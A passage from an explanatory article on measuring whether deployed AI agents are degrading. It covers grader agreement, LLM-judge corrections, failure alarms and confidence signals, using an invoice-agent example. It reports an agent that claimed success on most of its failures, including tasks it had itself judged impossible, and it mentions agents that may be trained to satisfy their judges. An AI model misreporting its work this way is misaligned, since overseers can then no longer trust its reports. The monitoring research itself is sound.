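They agree on 88 decisions, but much of that is unsurprising, since both call most decisions good. Two clerks who handed out 88 good grades and 12 bad ones at random would agree about 79% of the time (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12). Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds this chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

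$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.789}{1 - 0.789} \approx 0.43$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The value here is mediocre because, as the table shows, the second clerk agreed on only six of the 12 decisions that the first clerk called bad. This disagreement matters because bad decisions are the ones the operator most wants to find.

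Kappa also depends on how common bad grades are. If each clerk had called half of the decisions bad and they had still disagreed on 12, kappa would have been 0.76. Kappa can therefore change between a good month and a bad one even if the clerks are just as careful, so the operator should keep the full table too. A high kappa doesn't prove that the clerks are right, because they may have learned the same mistaken rule from the same manager.

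### Noisy grades and weak correlations

Disagreement between graders makes a good metric look worse than it is. By the earlier formula for unreliable measures, a true correlation of 0.70 between the health score and the clerk's weekly grades, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, would appear in the data as

$$0.70 \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.48$$

An operator who sees a correlation of 0.48 may drop a score worth keeping. Weaker correlations also take longer to establish. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the operator would need about 31 weeks of data instead of 14.

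Averaging two clerks' grades raises their reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 (by the Spearman–Brown formula) and the expected correlation to 0.54. The operator can also divide the observed correlation by $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.6}$ to estimate the underlying correlation, but should report both figures because the correction magnifies any mistake in the reliabilities. The correction is valid only for random error. If short notes get higher health scores and the clerk also likes them, this shared bias raises the observed correlation, and the correction would raise it further.

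### Reviewers and automatic tests

Software development offers the best evidence of how human graders and automatic checks differ on agents' work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions and judged that none was fit to add to its project without changes.

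Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its core function, all four came with too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken human developers. The study was small, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written the code and weren't maintainers, who decide what goes into a project.

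For its larger 2026 study, METR had four maintainers from three projects do a blind review of 296 solutions by AI agents and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only about 68% of the human solutions.

Human grades need to be read with caution, because the maintainers approved only 68% of solutions that had been accepted in their original reviews. METR treats the shortfall as noise in the maintainers' decisions, but standards may also have changed since those reviews, and some maintainers may have been judging code that a colleague had accepted. To adjust for the shortfall, METR divides each approval rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% approval scores 50%. The agents' scores were about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests after this adjustment, and about 35 points lower without it.

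The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on 47 solutions and could plausibly be anything from about 55% to 80%. The agent with 34% approval would then have an adjusted rate between 43% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would. The gap may be different for newer agents or in ordinary use.

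Some rejections were for code that didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and others were for poor style. An operator should also record the reasons, because a clerk might mark down an untidy note or a payment to the wrong supplier, and these are very different problems.

From older to newer models, scores on the automatic tests also rose about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' approval did. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when only the leading model at each date is counted. It is still a reason not to assume that automatic tests and human graders will show the same trend.

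Tests can also reject good work because, as OpenAI explains, developers often write them to check one particular change rather than to define what any valid solution must do. METR's maintainers looked at 31 solutions that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected one on only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found far more tests that were too strict, but it examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where such faults should be concentrated.

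### Extending the clerk's grades with an LLM judge

A clerk might grade 200 decisions a month, while an LLM judge can grade 10,000. The operator gives the judge the same files as the clerk, with outcomes, dates and scores removed, and uses the decisions both graded to measure the judge's errors.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of the decisions that the clerk calls good and fails 80% of those she calls bad. It passes 74% of all the agent's decisions. That 74% is a mixture of good decisions that it rightly passed and bad ones that it missed. If $\theta$ is the true share of good decisions, $q_1$ the share of good ones that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of bad ones that it fails, then the overall pass rate is

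$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for $\theta$, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.74 + 0.80 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} \approx 0.77$$

So about 77% of the decisions were good. METR's division by 68% uses the same formula, assuming that reviewers reject 32% of good solutions and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad solutions, the agent with 34% approval would score about 41% instead of 50%.

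The denominator, Youden's $J$, measures how well the judge separates good decisions from bad. Here it is 0.70, so the raw pass rate changes by only 0.70 percentage points for each one-point change in the share of good decisions. If that share falls from 90% to 80%, the judge's pass rate falls from 83% to 76%.

All this assumes that the clerk's grades are correct. Lee and colleagues assume that graders don't disagree or have settled their disagreements. When bad decisions are rare, small errors by the clerk can greatly distort the result. Suppose 10% of decisions are bad, the judge is perfect, and the clerk mislabels 5% of the good decisions and 5% of the bad ones. About a third of the decisions she calls bad are actually good, so the perfect judge appears to miss about a third of the bad ones. Having several clerks agree on the grades used for calibration is better than having one clerk grade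 more decisions.

Many checks of LLM judges against people are less thorough than that. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had three LLM judges rate test tasks for customer-service agents, then compared the ratings of 50 tasks with those of one human annotator, who was also an author of the paper. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, if two graders rank every pair of tasks in opposite orders, to 1, if they rank every pair in the same order. The results ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, which would mean the same order for 66% to 84% of pairs if there were no ties.

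Agreement was highest when the judges counted how many company rules a customer's requests would break (0.55 to 0.67), and lower when they rated how well the parts of a task fitted together on a ten-point scale (0.32 to 0.55). This suggests giving a judge specific things to check. But there was only one annotator, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the judges' errors. The tasks also came from five models of very different ability, which probably made them easier to rank. Rating test tasks accurately also doesn't guarantee that a judge will grade an agent's decisions accurately.

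### When the judge's errors change

To compare two periods with one set of error rates, the operator has to assume that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that a change in the share of good decisions does not by itself invalidate the comparison. The comparison becomes unreliable if bad decisions become harder to spot, because the judge then misses more of them.

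Suppose the judge still passes 90% of the invoice agent's good decisions in September. But the agent now explains its bad decisions more fluently, so the judge fails only 60% of them, down from 80%. The true share of good decisions has also dropped, from 77% to 70%. The judge passes 75% of the September decisions. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives 79%, so the agent appears to have improved by two points even though it has declined by seven.

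Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. He compared the accuracy of two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam-style questions with known answers, so he could check the judges' verdicts against the truth. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen | Mathematics | Biology |
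|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead into a deficit of 33 points, with an interval from −49 to −19 that excluded the true value. The judge's $J$ was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53, which was too wide to be useful.

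Fiedler compared two models rather than one agent over time, but the judge faces the same problem when an invoice agent's model is updated. He advises reporting $J$ for each model, along with the difference and its uncertainty. These figures can indicate a problem but can't guarantee a sound comparison. In mathematics, the difference in $J$ was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a false deficit. Small samples can also hide a change. If the clerk graded 200 random decisions in each month of the invoice example, a standard test would miss the judge's decline from 80% to 60% about a third of the time.

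The method in the last row, PPI++, is the one by which a health score can sharpen the clerk's estimate, with the judge in place of the score. Suppose the clerk calls 75% of her 200 decisions good, and the judge passes 71% of those 200 but 74% of all 10,000. Her sample was probably a little worse than average. With a weight of 0.64, which depends on how closely judge and clerk agree, the estimate becomes

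$$0.75 + 0.64 \times (0.74 - 0.71) \approx 0.77$$

PPI++ isn't foolproof, since it made Gemma's lead in biology three times too large, but it did get the direction right.

The operator's choice of method depends on whether the human grades are fresh or reused. 200 fresh grades from the clerk, used alone, estimate the share of good decisions to within about 5.8 percentage points. PPI++ narrows that to about 4.4. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the same 200 grades only to measure the judge's errors, does worse than ignoring the judge, at about 6.6. It does let the operator reuse old grades. With 2,000 from earlier months, the margin would be about 2.4 points and the clerk would have nothing new to grade. But nobody would then notice if the judge's errors had changed, and they are most likely to change when the agent does. Fresh grades in each period are therefore worth collecting to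 detect degradation, and they matter even more if developers train the agent to score well with the judge.

### Disputed cases and work beyond the grader's skill

Experts often disagree about hard cases, but in METR's study a yes-or-no grade exaggerated the disagreement. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions, but when they rated how close each one was to being acceptable, the average was about 90%, and about 85% of the solutions scored at least 80%. They disagreed with the original reviewers mainly about the last few improvements. When METR counted 80% as a pass for the agents too, its main result barely changed. These results are partial evidence against the conclusion some critics would draw from expert disagreement, that there is no fact for a health score to track. A clerk could similarly grade decisions on a scale from "I would have done the same" to "no competent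 clerk would do this", which separates a debatable escalation from a reckless payment.

For the most debatable invoices, a panel is better than one clerk. If three out of five clerks would accept a decision, the operator can record 0.6 without forcing them to agree. If an agent's average on such invoices falls from 0.8 to 0.5, its decisions have become less acceptable to the clerks, even if no single decision was clearly wrong. The clerks need to grade separately, because in a discussion they may defer to the most senior. A panel reduces random error but not a bias that all its members share.

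The objection that graders can't assess work beyond their skill is harder to answer. A clerk who doesn't know the tax rules for imports may approve a well-written mistake every time, and so may four colleagues who don't know them either. The operator can send those invoices to a tax specialist, or give the clerk a specialist's solution to compare with the agent's, much as METR's staff compared the agent's code with the human developer's. Neither method helps if the agent is better than any available specialist.

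Delayed outcomes can then be used to check the graders. The clerks still grade without knowing what happened, and a year later the operator compares their grades with the losses that auditors have found. If 4% of the approvals they called good led to a loss, against 12% of those they called bad, their grades helped to predict losses. If the share of "good" approvals that led to a loss rose from 2% for March to 5% for September, the clerks may have missed a decline in the agent's judgement. For this comparison, both months need the same time for losses to surface, and the invoices should be of similar difficulty. The evidence arrives too late to protect the company from the September decisions, and if losses are rare, it may take years to collect enough of them for a clear answer.

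## How well behavioural signals predict bad decisions

An operator with trustworthy grades or outcomes can test whether a behavioural signal correlates with bad decisions. Three studies from 2026 looked for behaviour that predicts whether a single run will fail. Such predictions don't show whether the agent is getting worse over time. An agent that fails 20% of its tasks in both March and September hasn't become worse, even if a metric identifies every failure.

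Testing a metric on single runs first is still sensible, because a metric that doesn't differ between failed and successful runs is unlikely to show that failures have become more common.

### Scoring a warning signal

Suppose the operator gives a risk score to each of five decisions by the invoice agent. The three good decisions score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the two bad ones score 0.5 and 0.8. There are six ways to pair a bad decision with a good one, and the bad decision has the higher score in five of them. The AUROC is that fraction, 5/6, or about 0.83.

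AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but an operator also has to choose a threshold to turn them into an alarm. A threshold of 0.5 flags both bad decisions and one of the three good ones, so recall (the share of failures flagged) is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm but halves the recall. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use, so two metrics with the same AUROC can have very different recall at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice.

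Lead time is how long before the end of the run the alarm goes off. An AUROC calculated from finished runs doesn't measure it. A metric could identify wrong payments perfectly and still not help prevent them if the alarm goes off only after the agent has paid.

### An alarm for desktop tasks

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate an Ubuntu desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent, built on the model Qwen3.7-Plus, fully solved 290 and failed 71. The failures include partly finished tasks, one run that the model provider's content filter cut off, and one that the benchmark's scoring program failed to score, so a failed run is only a rough stand-in for a bad decision.

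The agent's own reports were almost useless for judging whether it had solved a task. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success and none with an admission of failure. The agent claimed success 331 times and was right 80.7% of the time, barely above the 80.3% of all tasks it solved. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those made after fifty steps.

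The agent's instructions partly explain this. The agent was told to reserve the "fail" option for unrecoverable errors and not to question an earlier check on whether the task was possible. That check passed seven impossible tasks. On four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then claimed success.

Kumar and colleagues therefore ignored the claims and combined eight behavioural signals. These included the number of tokens and steps, phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles", and how often the agent announced a new approach and then repeated a recent action. Others measured how far the timing of the agent's steps and the changes on its screen differed from those in successful runs. The combination had an AUROC of 0.828, which was not significantly higher than the 0.802 from counting tokens alone (p = 0.10). In a stricter analysis, which chose the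 signals and fitted every model without the runs used for testing, the combination also scored 0.802.

### Why run length is the baseline to beat

Failed runs tend to be long, and in this study they were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones. Length is also easy to measure by counting tokens, so validation of any elaborate metric should test whether it improves on predictions made from length alone.

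Many signals also increase simply because a run is longer. Phrases that announce trouble or a change of plan appeared 25.6 times in the average failed run and 3.5 times in the average successful one, a ratio of about seven. Per ten calls to the model, the ratio was about three. If the invoice agent's failed runs contain more repeated look-ups, the operator should check whether they just contain more look-ups overall.

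Length in turn probably reflects how hard the task is. Kumar and colleagues could predict failure with an AUROC of 0.69 before the agent started on the task, from signals such as how long it spent checking whether the task was possible. Adding information about its plan raised the AUROC to 0.74. The agent had made few decisions by then, so there was little judgement to measure. A signal like this is useful for deciding which tasks to give to a person, but it will rise at quarter-end, when the invoices get harder, even if the agent decides as well as ever.

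### How the running-sum alarm works

A live alarm can't use the total length of a run, because nobody knows it until the run is over. CURA instead keeps a running sum, a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM. At each step it takes six signals and measures how many standard deviations each one is from its normal value, counting deviations in the risky direction as positive. It adds these up to get $S_t$ and updates the running sum $W_t$:

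$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

The alarm goes off when $W_t$ reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 in the main results. Subtracting 0.5 at each step keeps the sum low while the agent behaves normally. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long healthy stretch doesn't mask later trouble.

| Step (invented figures) | Combined signal $S_t$ | Running sum $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
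| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 6 | −1.5 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 18.0 (alarm) |

The normal-looking sixth step lowers the sum without resetting it, and the alarm goes off two steps later.

Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold using only successful runs, so an operator could set up such an alarm without collecting any failures first. The method has a statistical guarantee that the false-alarm rate will probably stay below a chosen limit, here 10%, as long as new successful runs resemble the old ones. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the alarm will detect.

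At this setting the alarm detected 30 of the 71 failures (42.3%) and flagged 19 of the 290 successes (6.6%). For the failures it detected, the median lead time was 31 steps. That is plenty of time to intervene, but it also reflects the alarm's tendency to detect long failures. If every step scores a slightly worrying 1.0, the sum grows by 0.5 a step and takes 34 steps to reach the threshold, but half of all the failures were over by about step 23. Recall was 61% on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent often struggled for a long time, but the alarm detected only two of nine failures in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player.

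The combination also did better than length in live detection. With the same 10% limit on false alarms, a running sum of tokens and a rule that flagged any run reaching step 40 each detected 34% of failures. CURA detected six more failures than either, which is modest evidence. With a 20% limit, its recall was 61%, compared with 38% for the token sum and 46% for the step rule. With a 5% limit, it was roughly level with the token sum. Recall fell by three to five points when the researchers tested thresholds on successful runs they hadn't used to set them.

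The researchers also tried acting on the alarm. They reran 70 of the failed tasks, and Claude Opus 5 stepped in with advice or a new plan whenever a more sensitive version of the alarm went off. It stepped in on 38 tasks, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. The researchers estimated that ordinary variation between attempts could account for 13 of these successes, and they didn't compare the alarm with stepping in at random moments. They also reran the 46 successful tasks that the more sensitive alarm had flagged, and eight failed. Stopping every flagged run would have been worse. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would have saved 28% of the tokens but cut the share of solved tasks from 80% to 72%.

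### Other agents, other signs of failure

Kumar and colleagues gave the same 361 tasks to a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which solved 113 of them. This agent tended to fail by repeating itself, and 147 of its runs reached the 100-step limit. Revisiting screens predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.77, and repeating actions did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Repetition was not among the best predictors for the stronger agent, which usually stopped well before the limit and reported success.

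Token count predicted failure about equally well in both agents, with an AUROC of 0.82 for the weaker agent and 0.80 for the stronger. Adding the signal for unexpected screen changes to length raised the AUROC for the stronger agent but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.77 for the weaker one. The weaker agent also declared failure more often, doing so 142 times.

Changing part of an agent can also make the alarm less accurate. When the researchers replaced the stronger agent's planner with Claude Opus 5 and left the alarm unchanged, AUROC fell to 0.72 and the false-alarm rate tripled. The new planner was retrying tasks the original agent had failed, so harder tasks may explain part of the increase. Even so, an operator who upgrades the invoice agent's model and then sees three times as many alarms shouldn't conclude that the new model has worse judgement.

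Some bad decisions do not show in the agent's behaviour. In one document-editing task, the agent based its plan on wrong assumptions about the required style and carried it out smoothly. The result would have scored 0.29. Given the right content, the same agent scored 0.99, yet it behaved no differently in the two runs. The invoice agent would look just as healthy if it wrongly believed that company policy allowed suppliers to charge 10% above the purchase order. It would open the right documents, notice the higher price and approve the invoice without hesitation.

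### Confidence halfway through and at the end

An operator can also ask the agent how confident it is. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this at every step while agents searched the web for answers to difficult questions. They tested five openly available models on 646 questions, with eight attempts at each. They also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the models assigned to the words they wrote.

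Confidence at the final step predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 and a range of 0.74 to 0.92 across the 15 combinations of model and question set. Halfway through a run, none of the five signals averaged more than 0.60. Even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70.

Low confidence predicts failure better at the end of a run than halfway through, when an operator could still intervene. If the operator flagged every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point, they would catch 96% of the runs that go on to fail. But only 64% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs, so the rule would be little better than flagging everything. At the end of the run, the same rule would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs would be failures.

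Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried some of the clues separately and then combined them. The fourth search, made when its confidence was 55%, led it to Francis L. Bartels, and it finished at 95%. Stopping the run at 55% would have prevented a correct answer. High confidence halfway through a run can also mislead if it refers to a line of search that the agent later drops.

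Such switches are common. On the BrowseComp question set, 87% of runs contained at least one, and the average run had 8.5. Li and colleagues found them by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach", the kind of phrase that CURA counts as a warning sign. Both uses are reasonable, because agents switch more on hard questions and need to switch to solve them. GLM-4.7 switched about 11 times per run on the hardest BrowseComp questions and three times on the easiest. An operator who treats every change of plan as a symptom may penalise the invoice agent for giving up on a bad idea.

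The evidence for path switching as the cause is good but incomplete. Just before GLM-4.7's last switch, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57, depending on how hard the questions were. Five steps after the switch, the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.82, so question difficulty alone can't explain the change. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more information. Nobody can know at the time of a switch that it will be the last.

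The early signal may also have been weak because the researchers' main question during the run was how likely the next step was to find useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. However, they tried two versions that asked about the final answer, with one model on two of the question sets, and the early signal was still weak.

The limit of 0.60 doesn't apply to all tasks. On 89 command-line tasks, three of the models had halfway AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Only half of those runs contained a switch, perhaps because changes to files persist and make it hard to start again. An outside observer can also make better predictions than the agent midway through a run. When another model read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and looked for signs such as repeated failed searches, its halfway AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end,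 the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81.

The result also doesn't rule out run length as an early signal. Li and colleagues compared runs at the same fraction of their total length, so step 10 of a 20-step run was matched with step 40 of an 80-step run. A live alarm can use the number of steps taken so far, so it could flag the longer run when it reaches step 40.

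### Why a claim of success differs from a confidence score

CURA's agent claimed success in 90% of its failures, while the agents in *Last Step Matters* gave final confidence scores that separated failures from successes quite well. These results are compatible because CURA's agent was not asked for a numerical score. It could only claim completion or not, and its instructions pushed it towards one of those answers.

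Suppose the invoice agent reports "done" on all of 100 invoices but, when asked, gives 95% confidence on 80 and 60% on the other 20. The operator can't tell from the reports which invoices to check, but might be able to from the confidence scores. The scores can be useful for ranking the invoices even if they are much too high. In the runs that Li and colleagues analysed for early prediction, average confidence at the end was 65%, although only 31% of the runs succeeded. If those agents had given a yes or no answer instead, they would probably have claimed success in many failed runs.

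The agents and tasks also differ, and that may matter more. In the software-repair tests by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates from a second agent that reviewed the finished work did little better than chance. Results range from near chance to 0.92, so an operator can't assume that confidence scores will predict a particular agent's bad decisions. The operator has to test them on that agent, and 200 graded invoices, each with a confidence score, would be a reasonable start.

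### Variety of tool calls as a sign of meltdown

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose a metric for a more dramatic kind of failure. They use "meltdown" for the point at which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent results. Their Meltdown Onset Point is the first step at which the agent's choice of tools becomes too disorderly, as measured by entropy over its last five tool calls. If $p_i$ is the share of those calls that went to tool $i$, the entropy in bits is

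$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The metric reports a meltdown when $H$ exceeds 1.711 bits and is also higher than it was five steps earlier.

| Last five tool calls | Entropy | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| All to one tool | 0 bits | No |
| Two tools, used three times and twice | 0.97 bits | No |
| Three tools, used twice, twice and once | 1.52 bits | No |
| Four tools, one of them used twice | 1.92 bits | Yes |
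| Five different tools | 2.32 bits | Yes |

An agent therefore has to use at least four different tools in five calls to trigger the metric. The paper's definition of meltdown includes looping, but the simplest loops get the healthiest possible score. If the invoice agent gets stuck and queries the ledger five times in a row, its entropy is zero. If it opens the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery note and the bank details with separate tools and then approves payment, its entropy is 2.32 bits. The company wants the agent to work this way, but the metric will flag a meltdown if the preceding calls were less varied.

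Khanal and colleagues applied the metric to ten models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. On the longest tasks, the metric flagged meltdowns most often in DeepSeek V3 (19% of runs) and MiniMax M2.5 (13%), the two models with the best scores for completing parts of those tasks. It flagged none in Llama 3.1 8B, which solved only 8% of the longest tasks. Stronger models didn't always have higher rates, though, since Kimi K2.5 was nearly as good as the leaders and had a rate of 4%.

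The paper attributes this to strong models trying elaborate strategies that sometimes get out of control. That may be true, but the paper's example is an agent calling the same tool repeatedly with slightly different inputs, which would lower the entropy. A simpler explanation is that capable agents use more of their tools.

An operator can't learn from comparing models what a rise in the metric means for any one of them. In an invented example, a strong model succeeds in 85% of its unflagged runs and 60% of its flagged ones, and the metric flags 19% of its runs. A weak model succeeds in 8% of its unflagged runs and 4% of its flagged ones, and the metric flags 1%. Within each model, flagged runs succeed less often. But the strong model is flagged far more often and succeeds in about 80% of its runs overall, compared with about 8% for the weak model, so across models flags appear to go along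 with success. To validate the metric for monitoring, an operator would have to compare flagged and unflagged runs of the same agent on tasks of similar difficulty.

The paper also reports little validation of the metric. The main text describes choosing the thresholds by having people label a sample of runs as meltdowns or not. But in the appendix of the version dated 1 April 2026, the precision and recall table is blank, and a note defers the full labelling to future work. The thresholds actually used came from an automatic calibration on 1,590 runs of short tasks. Until someone compares the flags with labelled meltdowns, the 19% measures only how often DeepSeek V3 suddenly used a wider range of tools.

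### From flagged runs to a declining agent

Even a properly tested alarm gives mostly false alarms if failures are rare. In CURA's main results just under 20% of runs failed, and 30 of the 49 alarms were true, or 61%. Now suppose the same alarm monitors 1,000 runs of an agent that fails only 5% of the time. It detects about 21 of the 50 failures and flags about 62 of the 950 successes, so only 25% of its alarms are true. At a failure rate of 1%, about 6% are. In general, if $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

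$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

AUROC, recall and false-alarm rate can all stay the same while the share of alarms that are correct falls sharply. Testing an alarm on a difficult benchmark therefore makes it look more trustworthy than it would be on an agent that rarely fails. An alarm that is correct 25% of the time may still be useful, because someone reviewing flagged runs will find five times as many failures per hour as someone picking runs at random.

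Using the alarm to detect degradation is harder. The obvious method is to track the share of runs it flags, which is $rp + f(1-p)$. If the failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, that share rises only from 8.3% to 10.1%, because most of the original flags were false alarms. By the earlier sample-size formula, the operator would need about 4,100 runs in each period to detect the change reliably, compared with about 430 if clerks graded the runs directly. The alarm could still be quicker, because it needs no clerks and an agent that handles 10,000 invoices a month produces 4,100 runs in less than two weeks.

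The share of runs flagged would also reach 10.1% if the failure rate stayed at 5% and the false-alarm rate rose from 6.6% to 8.4%. Harder invoices or a wordier model could easily cause that increase. The false-alarm rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues changed the planner, and tripling it from 6.6% would raise the flagged share to about 21% with no additional failures. To interpret a rise in alarms, the operator has to grade a fresh sample of flagged and unflagged runs and see whether failures have become more common or the alarm has become less accurate.

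### Can a metric move before graders notice?

The health score is most valuable if it falls before the clerk's grades do. Tanner calls such a signal a "leading indicator", and *Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) at first appeared to have found one. The study followed Ada, a research assistant built on Claude Sonnet, with a character defined by a 4,200-token description in its instructions. Tanner asked Ada the same questions 50 times each, with varying amounts of irrelevant text before them.

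Ada began every reply to a challenge about its identity with "I" when there was little irrelevant text, but with "This" when there were about 155,000 tokens of it. The model also began with "This" when it had no character description. At about 280,000 tokens, Ada's opening phrases in reply to a different question were also less varied, with 54% lower entropy. The quality ratings stayed at 5 out of 5 throughout, so the signals seemed to show a decline that a human grader couldn't yet detect.

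However, the irrelevant text was one passage repeated over and over. When Tanner replaced it with varied text, the study's main measure, which compares how differently Ada responds to different questions, didn't change up to 150,000 tokens. The earlier change was therefore a reaction to the repetition, not to the length of the session. The results for first words and opening phrases came from the same repetitive text, and Tanner hadn't yet rerun those tests with varied text. Tanner reports all this plainly and says that the proposed alarm thresholds need to be set again.

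The ratings were also weak evidence that quality had held up, because they came from Tanner, who knew the agent well. If they were accurate, quality was still perfect at the greatest length tested, so there was no decline for the signals to predict.

When a health metric falls but an agent's grades stay steady, the operator can tell an early warning from a false alarm only by measuring quality again later. Suppose a company runs 40 agents, and the health score falls sharply in ten of them while their results on held-out tasks remain good. Eight weeks later, results on the same tasks have declined for four of those ten agents and three of the other 30. A rate of 40% compared with 10% would suggest that the score gives early warning, although with so few agents the difference could still be luck. If both rates were 10%, the falling scores would have been false alarms. The company has to choose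 the eight-week interval in advance, because almost any agent will have a bad month eventually. It also has to leave some of the ten agents unrepaired, because a repair might prevent the decline that the score predicted.

A metric can also seem to give early warning of bad decisions only because the grades are imprecise. The health score covers 10,000 invoices a month and the clerk grades 200, so a small decline may show up in the score first even if both measure the same thing at the same time. To check, the operator can have clerks grade a much larger sample of the agent's decisions from the week the score fell. If those decisions were already worse, the score detected an existing decline sooner than the clerk's usual sample could. That is still useful, but it gives the operator less time to act than a true leading indicator would, because the agent is already paying the wrong invoices.

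## Causing a known decline to test the metric

A company that waits for its agents to get worse may see only a few cases a year, and something else will usually have changed at the same time. If the invoice agent's health score and accuracy both fall in March, a run of disputed invoices could explain both. To rule this out, the operator can copy the agent, damage some of the copies by a known amount and give every copy the same invoices. Apart from chance, the damage is the only difference between the copies, so if the damaged ones score lower, the damage must be the cause.

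A score that fell after every change would also pass this test. To check discriminant validity, the operator therefore needs more copies with harmless changes, such as renamed tools or shorter notes.

| | Score falls | Score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions got worse | Correct alarm | Missed decline |
| Decisions are as good as before | False alarm | Correct silence |

Suppose the agent's instructions contain eight checks, such as comparing the quantities billed with the delivery note. The operator creates some versions of the agent with one, two or four checks removed and others with harmless changes, then runs ten copies of each version on the same 100 held-out invoices. Score A depends on how often the agent approves an invoice whose documents disagree. Score B is the original health score. On both scores, 1 means healthy.

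| Change (invented figures) | Right on held-out invoices | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One check removed | 86% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Two checks removed | 81% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Four checks removed | 70% | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Tools renamed | 90% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Documents opened in a new order | 90% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Notes shortened | 90% | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Score A passes because it falls as the decisions get worse and hardly changes otherwise. Score B fails both halves of the test. An agent with fewer checks to make opens fewer documents and finishes sooner, so Score B rises as the decisions get worse. Renaming the tools lowers Score B because the agent's tool calls no longer match its past ones.

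Chance matters here too. If the scores of identical copies have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two groups of ten has a margin of error of

$$2.1 \times 0.03 \times \sqrt{2/10} \approx 0.03$$

Score A's fall of 0.04 after the loss of one check is therefore probably real. For the harmless changes, the operator should show that any change in the score is too small to matter. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough, since a small, noisy test would find that for almost any score. Score A changed by −0.01, give or take 0.03, after the notes got shorter, which is well short of the 0.10 drop that sets off the alarm. The operator also has to use the held-out invoices to confirm that the harmless changes really are harmless, because a new tool name might confuse the agent.

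Small amounts of damage are the most informative. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a simulation in which a monitor flagged all seven altered agents and none of the other ten. But the altered agents had drifted to between 3.3 and 8.3 times the alarm limit, while the others were at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times the limit. Because no altered agent was close to the limit, the test was easy and doesn't show how small a change the monitor can detect.

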